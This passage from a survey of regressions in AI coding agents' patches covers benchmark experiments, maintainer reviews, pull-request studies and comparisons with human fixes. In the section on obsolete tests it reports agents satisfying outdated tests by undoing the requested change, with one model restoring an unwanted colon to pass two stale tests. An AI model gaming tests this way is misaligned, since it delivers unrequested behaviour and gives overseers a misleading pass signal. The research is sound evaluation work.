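A real observer will sometimes reject correct work. To measure the harm this does, Cuadron and Gupta sent the failure message after a fixed share of correct submissions as well as after every faulty one. They ran one conversation on each of 100 chains.

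| Correct submissions rejected | Chains completed by GPT-5.6 Sol | Chains completed by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback at all | 44% | 49% |
| None | 60% | 64% |
| 10% | 58% | 64% |
| 20% | 54% | 58% |
| 50% | 47% | 53% |

When one correct submission in ten was rejected, the two models lost at most two points of completion. When half were rejected, they lost most of the benefit of feedback but did no worse than with no feedback. The agents nearly always changed something after a false alarm, but they broke correct work in fewer than 2% of these rounds. Wasted effort was the larger problem, as about a third of all model calls went into repairing correct code when the false-alarm rate was 50%.

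False alarms were more harmful in new conversations, where the agent did not know how the code had come about. Between 3.5% and 11.4% of the unnecessary repairs in those conversations broke a passing test. Claude Opus 5.5's regression rate was 20% without feedback and 28% with accurate feedback. It rose to 41% when one in ten correct submissions was rejected, although the model still completed slightly more chains than without feedback. The other models with finished results showed smaller increases or none at that rate of false alarms.

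A team that automatically sends test failures back to its agents has a reason to remove flaky tests first. If each protected test fails at random once in a thousand runs, a suite of 100 tests would raise a false alarm on about one in ten correct submissions.

### Training agents to write better tests

An agent could also supply the missing check by writing a test from the issue, but if it misunderstands the issue, the same mistake may end up in both the patch and the test. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the two tasks to separate agents to try to avoid this.

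The test agent sees the issue and the faulty code, but no patch. It writes a test, the exact command to run it and a short description of the behaviour it checks. The harness accepts the test only if it fails on the faulty code, and the test agent has up to five attempts. The repair agent then writes a patch without seeing the test. If the patch fails the test, the repair agent receives the output and may revise the patch up to five times, but it cannot change the test. The harness submits the first patch that passes.

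Both agents use Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Tao and colleagues first trained the test agent on 5,000 examples from a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning. A test earned no reward unless it failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' repair. Beyond that, the reward depended on how well the test told correct patches from incorrect ones, as measured by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches that pass + share of incorrect patches that fail).

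A test that accepts every patch or rejects every patch scores only 0.5. Before training, 22% of issues had a test that failed without the developers' repair and passed with it. Training raised this share to 62%. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 88% without this training.

The repair agent was trained separately with a reward that accounted for regressions. A patch that passed one chosen target test but failed the official grading earned 0.2. A patch that passed both earned 1.0 after a revision, or 1.5 if it needed none. A repair that broke a protected test therefore lost most of its reward, much as it would under the r = T × P formula.

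| Source of the test on SWE-bench Verified | Resolved by the untrained repair agent | Resolved by the trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The official target tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Poor tests were worse than none because the repair agent changed its patches to satisfy mistaken requirements. Good tests helped, but most of the 11.4-point gain from the untrained system to the fully trained one came from better first patches. Tests from the trained system then added 4.3 points.

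The extra work was moderate. In the 120 runs that entered the revision stage, the repair agent needed 13 more turns on average, and one run in ten needed 34 or more. The test agent could also use up to 60 turns per issue, although its test could serve several repair runs. Tao and colleagues trained the test agent only on Python, and success in other languages ranged from 67% for Rust to 2% for Java.

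These figures do not isolate the method's effect on protected tests, because an issue counts as resolved only if it is repaired and no regression is detected. A large direct effect is unlikely because the method requires each test to fail before the repair. Such a test checks the requested behaviour, so it is effectively a target test. The harness would reject the invoice test because it passes on the original code.

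Such a test can still catch a regression that also prevents the repair from working. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the repair agent had to correct how Django combines conditions with "exclusive or" on databases that lack this operation. Its first patch caused infinite recursion, which broke the target test and all six protected tests. The generated test failed with the same error, and after one revision the target test and all six protected tests passed. If the patch had worked as requested and damaged only a distant feature, the generated test would have passed and the harness would have submitted the patch immediately.

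## Regressions in real projects and in human fixes

Benchmarks find regressions by running a fixed list of tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch before merging it, and users may later report damage that both the tests and the maintainer missed. Reviews and user reports can reveal regressions that a benchmark misses, but maintainers also reject or undo changes for many other reasons.

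### Maintainers' verdicts on agent patches

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches to their projects. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. Five models had written the patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's grader, and METR counted any that had failed it as rejected.

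The maintainers saw each patch as a pull request in a private copy of the project and either accepted it or asked for changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style or remembered the original fix. They also reviewed 47 of the developers' reference patches under the same conditions. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged all of them years before or more recently. METR therefore adjusts the agents' results for the strictness of the reviewers:

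adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate of agent patches / acceptance rate of reference patches.

An agent with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the share of issues that the grader counted as resolved. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the grader on about 58% of issues and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly four in ten of the agent patches that passed the grader, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human patches.

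METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the adjusted gap because it is calculated as if the 68% acceptance rate for reference patches were exact. That rate comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%.

Most of this gap probably has little to do with regressions. METR charts, for each model, the main reason maintainers gave for rejecting each patch, which was that it did not work properly, broke other code or was of poor quality. Simon Ritter, of the Java company Azul, noted in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. METR's own comments on the differences between models concern the other two reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader more often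 than its predecessor but had more patches that did not work properly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on code quality, and GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

Ritter's inference that an agent's patch works for the project once it has passed the grader is less well supported than it looks. Any patch that broke a protected test had already failed the grader, so METR's chart counts it as a grader failure and not as broken code. The maintainers also had no automated checks and had to spot damage by reading. Wang and colleagues found that about 8% of patches that passed the official tests failed the project's full suite, and a reader could easily miss such failures.

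METR's definition of the category is also narrow, covering only patches that touch unrelated code and break it. The date-parser patch edits the right function but breaks a caller in another file, so a maintainer might have put it under faulty functionality instead. The low share therefore means that maintainers seldom noticed this kind of damage in patches that had already passed the tests. It does not measure how often agents cause regressions.

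The newest model in the review, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later models might do better or worse. Each agent also had one attempt and no chance to respond to the review, while most human developers revise their patches after comments.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a newer benchmark that also uses maintainers' standards. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark has 150 tasks, and the maintainers' grading criteria include whether a patch avoids regressions. A patch fails if it misses any criterion that a maintainer would consider essential for merging. The pass rate therefore combines regressions with other faults, as SWE-bench's verdict does. Separate results for each criterion would show how often a maintainer's standard, rather than an existing test,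 identifies a regression.

Security repairs offer some evidence on a more recent model. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University gave agents 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects to fix. Many benchmarks for such repairs check only whether the input that triggered the bug still crashes the program. The researchers also ran the tests that maintainers had added with their own fixes. Of the patches by Claude Opus 4.7 that stopped the crash, a third failed those tests.

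One example is a crash in the programming language PHP. A patch can correct the faulty logic, as the maintainers did, or raise an error whenever the inputs look unusual. The second patch stops the crash but also rejects calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both pass PHP's existing tests, and only the maintainers' new test distinguishes them. The one-third failure rate is not a regression rate, because some of the failing patches left the underlying flaw in place, and in one case the fix was correct but the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file.

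### Failed checks on pull requests

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five agents on GitHub. The projects merged 71% of all the pull requests and 64% of the bug fixes, a lower share than for any other kind of task except performance improvements.

Pull requests that projects did not merge tended to have more failed checks. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the probability that the unmerged one had more failures was 24 percentage points higher than the probability that the merged one did. Each additional failed check was associated with 15% lower odds of a merge. A pull request with a 71% chance of being merged would have about a 68% chance with one more failed check, and about 61% with three more. Failed checks may not have caused all these rejections, since a difficult task can lead both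 to failures and to a design that the maintainers dislike.

Ehsani and colleagues then sampled 600 rejected pull requests to find the main reason for each rejection. They attributed 99 of them (17%) to failed builds or tests, 19 to incorrect code and 15 to incomplete code. Another 228 had received no meaningful human response, and 142 duplicated other work. The researchers spread the sample across the five agents, although OpenAI Codex had submitted about two-thirds of all the pull requests, so the 17% may differ from the share among all rejected pull requests.

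A failed check can have several causes, and only one of them is a regression:

| What went wrong | Regression? |
|---|---|
| A test that passed before the patch now fails | Yes, unless the requested change made the test obsolete |
| A new test for the requested behaviour fails | No, the change is incomplete or wrong |
| A style checker objects to the formatting | No |
| The patch conflicts with somebody else's recent edits | No |
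| The same test failed before the patch | No, the agent inherited the failure |
| A flaky test fails, or the server cannot download a package | No |

Ehsani and colleagues counted every kind of failed check, including style checks. One of their examples of a failed build or test is a maintainer's request to resolve conflicting edits. To identify regressions, researchers would have to compare test results before and after the patch, as a benchmark does, and examine every version of a pull request. Ehsani and colleagues recorded only the checks on the last version, so a regression that the agent introduced and then fixed during review would not appear in their data.

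Bug fixes account for 8,106 of these pull requests. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 326 of the rejected ones by hand and sorted the causes into 12 groups. This list is useful for improving agents, but because it covers only rejected pull requests, it leaves out the most harmful regressions, which pass every check and can reach users.

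Passing checks may also reveal little about an agent's changes. Dipongkor and colleagues studied 4,882 agent pull requests and found that the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had added in Java, but only 27.0% in Python (cited in Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026, *Testing with Coding Agents*). These percentages cover only added lines, so they do not measure how well the tests protect older code.

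### Old tests that agents leave in place

When a correct change makes a test obsolete, somebody has to update or delete the test. Milanese and colleagues compared how often people and agents do this. They collected 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. In 18,375 of these, they found traces of a coding agent, such as its name on a commit.

Pull requests involving an agent added tests more often than other pull requests of the same size in the same project, but modified and deleted existing tests less often. Depending on the context, their odds of modifying a test were 0.70 to 0.76 times as high, and their odds of deleting one 0.51 to 0.77 times as high. If people in a project deleted tests in 10% of their pull requests, these odds would mean deletions in about 5% to 8% of pull requests involving an agent.

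Milanese and colleagues point out that adding a test is fairly self-contained. To change or delete one, a developer has to understand what it checks and why that should change. If an agent changes `parse_date` as requested but leaves the old test that expects `None`, that test will fail in every later run. Each later agent or developer then has to work out whether the failure matters, and people who are used to seeing it may overlook a new one.

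The agent could instead pass the test by keeping the behaviour it was asked to change. It might make `parse_date` return `None` again, or raise the error only in a new function that nobody calls. Claude Fable 5 made this kind of mistake in the lkml case, when it restored an unwanted colon to satisfy two outdated tests.

The first outcome is probably less common in this collection than the second, because maintainers merged all of these pull requests and would often have noticed a failing test, but had no reason to look at a passing one. The benchmark results in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* are consistent with this, since the agents relied on failures to find tests that needed work.

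Milanese and colleagues did not establish how many of the unchanged tests were obsolete, so the difference is not direct evidence of neglect. People may give agents more tasks that add features and fewer that replace old behaviour. Leaving tests alone can also be the right decision, because deleting a failing test may hide a real regression. The two groups also partly overlap, because people worked on the agents' pull requests too, and some of the other pull requests may contain undetected agent code.

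Human practice is also an imperfect standard. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Pinto and colleagues of six Java programs, in which developers deleted tests that failed after a change more often than they repaired them, usually after the code under test had disappeared. Levin and Yehudai examined 61 Java projects in 2017 and found that in half of them, fewer than a quarter of bug-fixing commits changed any tests, although many of the other fixes may not have needed a test change.

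### How often human fixes go wrong

Developers also introduce faults when they repair code. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) examined a sample of fixes for post-release bugs in four large operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system developed over 12 years. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes were incorrect and affected users.

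Fixes for concurrency bugs were incorrect more often, at 39%. These bugs arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another. They may appear only when events happen in a particular order, so an ordinary test can pass many times before one shows up.

Yin and colleagues also found that the developers and reviewers of incorrect fixes often knew too little about the code. In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never worked on the files before. Estimating how much unfamiliarity raises the risk would also require the same figure for correct fixes. Still, the finding resembles the results from BOBA-bench, where agents often broke behaviour from requests they no longer remembered.

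These percentages may include incomplete fixes, so they are not regression rates. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate closer to a regression rate from Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement. He says that roughly 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and that the share has exceeded 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

A simple comparison between these figures and the agents' results may be misleading. If each human repair had an independent 7% chance of introducing a defect, a series of 20 repairs would have a 77% chance of introducing at least one. Claude Opus 5.5 caused a regression in 23% of its 20-request chains in BOBA-bench, so by this calculation the agent would look much safer than a human developer.

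The two rates are not comparable because they come from different ways of finding faults. Jones counted all defects in repairs, including those that no existing test could detect, while a benchmark counts only failures among the tests it runs. Users have months or years to find a bad fix in an operating system, but a benchmark checks each patch once, right after submission. An agent could have a low regression rate in a benchmark and still cause many faults that users would eventually report.

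Other differences would make people look better. Yin and colleagues examined fixes that developers had usually tested and reviewed before release. That process had already removed many mistakes, whereas benchmarks grade whatever the agent submits. The code also differs. A repair deep inside an operating system may be far more dangerous than a new method in a Python library of a few hundred lines. These differences work in opposite directions, and no simple correction can convert one rate into the other.

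Benchmarks cannot show how often developers' own fixes cause regressions. Their lists of protected tests exclude any test that the developers' fix breaks, so the human regression rate on those tests is zero by construction.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare people and agents directly, researchers would have to give both the same request, starting code, documentation and tools. The human developers must not know the original fix. Researchers should either collect all first submissions before any review or let both groups revise their work after the same comments. METR's review meets only some of these conditions. It used the same reviewers for human and agent patches, but the human patches had already been through a project's review once, and METR warns against a direct comparison.

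The choice of tests also has to be neutral. Researchers could start with every test that passes before the request and ask judges to identify those that the request makes obsolete. The judges should not know who wrote each patch. All remaining tests would count as protected, whichever solution the person or agent chose. Researchers could then use additional tests or a blind review to look for damage that the existing suite doesn't cover.

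The result would depend on which people took part. A maintainer who has worked on a project for ten years knows many of its unwritten expectations, while a newcomer has to discover them much as an agent does. A comparison with newcomers would help show whether agents break unfamiliar code more often than people do. Experienced maintainers are the relevant comparison for a project deciding whether to give repairs to an agent or to its own staff.

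Researchers could also follow ordinary pull requests after they are merged and count those that later needed a repair or were reverted (undone). This would cover real work and far more patches than an experiment could, but reverts alone are a poor measure of regressions. A project may revert a correct change because it is not ready for release, or repair a serious regression without reverting anything. Researchers would have to read the reason for each revert and follow human and agent patches for the same length of time.

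Studies comparing agents with people also need to compare patches within the same project. In the invented figures below, agents' patches are more likely than people's to break working behaviour in both projects, but agents do most of their work in the project where breakages are rare.

| | Robust project | Fragile project | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human patches that break something | 2 of 100 (2%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |
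| Agent patches that break something | 36 of 900 (4%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |

The combined figures make the agents look about twice as safe. Combined figures are also misleading in the data on tests. Across all 391 projects, Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported and human pull requests changed test code almost equally often, 60.1% against 59.4%. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds of a pull request changing test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved.

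Comparing agents' and people's patches within a project does not remove the effect of review. If maintainers check agents' patches more strictly than their colleagues', the agents' merged patches may cause few regressions because reviewers caught other regressions before merging. The regression rate after merging would then depend on both the agent and its reviewers. That rate is useful to a project that plans to keep reviewing every patch, but it would underestimate the danger of merging agents' patches without review.

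*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Banik et al., 2026) compares how often human and agent pull requests introduce breaking changes. A breaking change to a library can stop outside code written for the old version from working with the new one. The title suggests that the risk from agents may depend on whether they are building something new or maintaining old code. Developers sometimes break compatibility on purpose, for instance to remove a function they had planned to retire, so a breaking change is a regression only if the task did not call for it.
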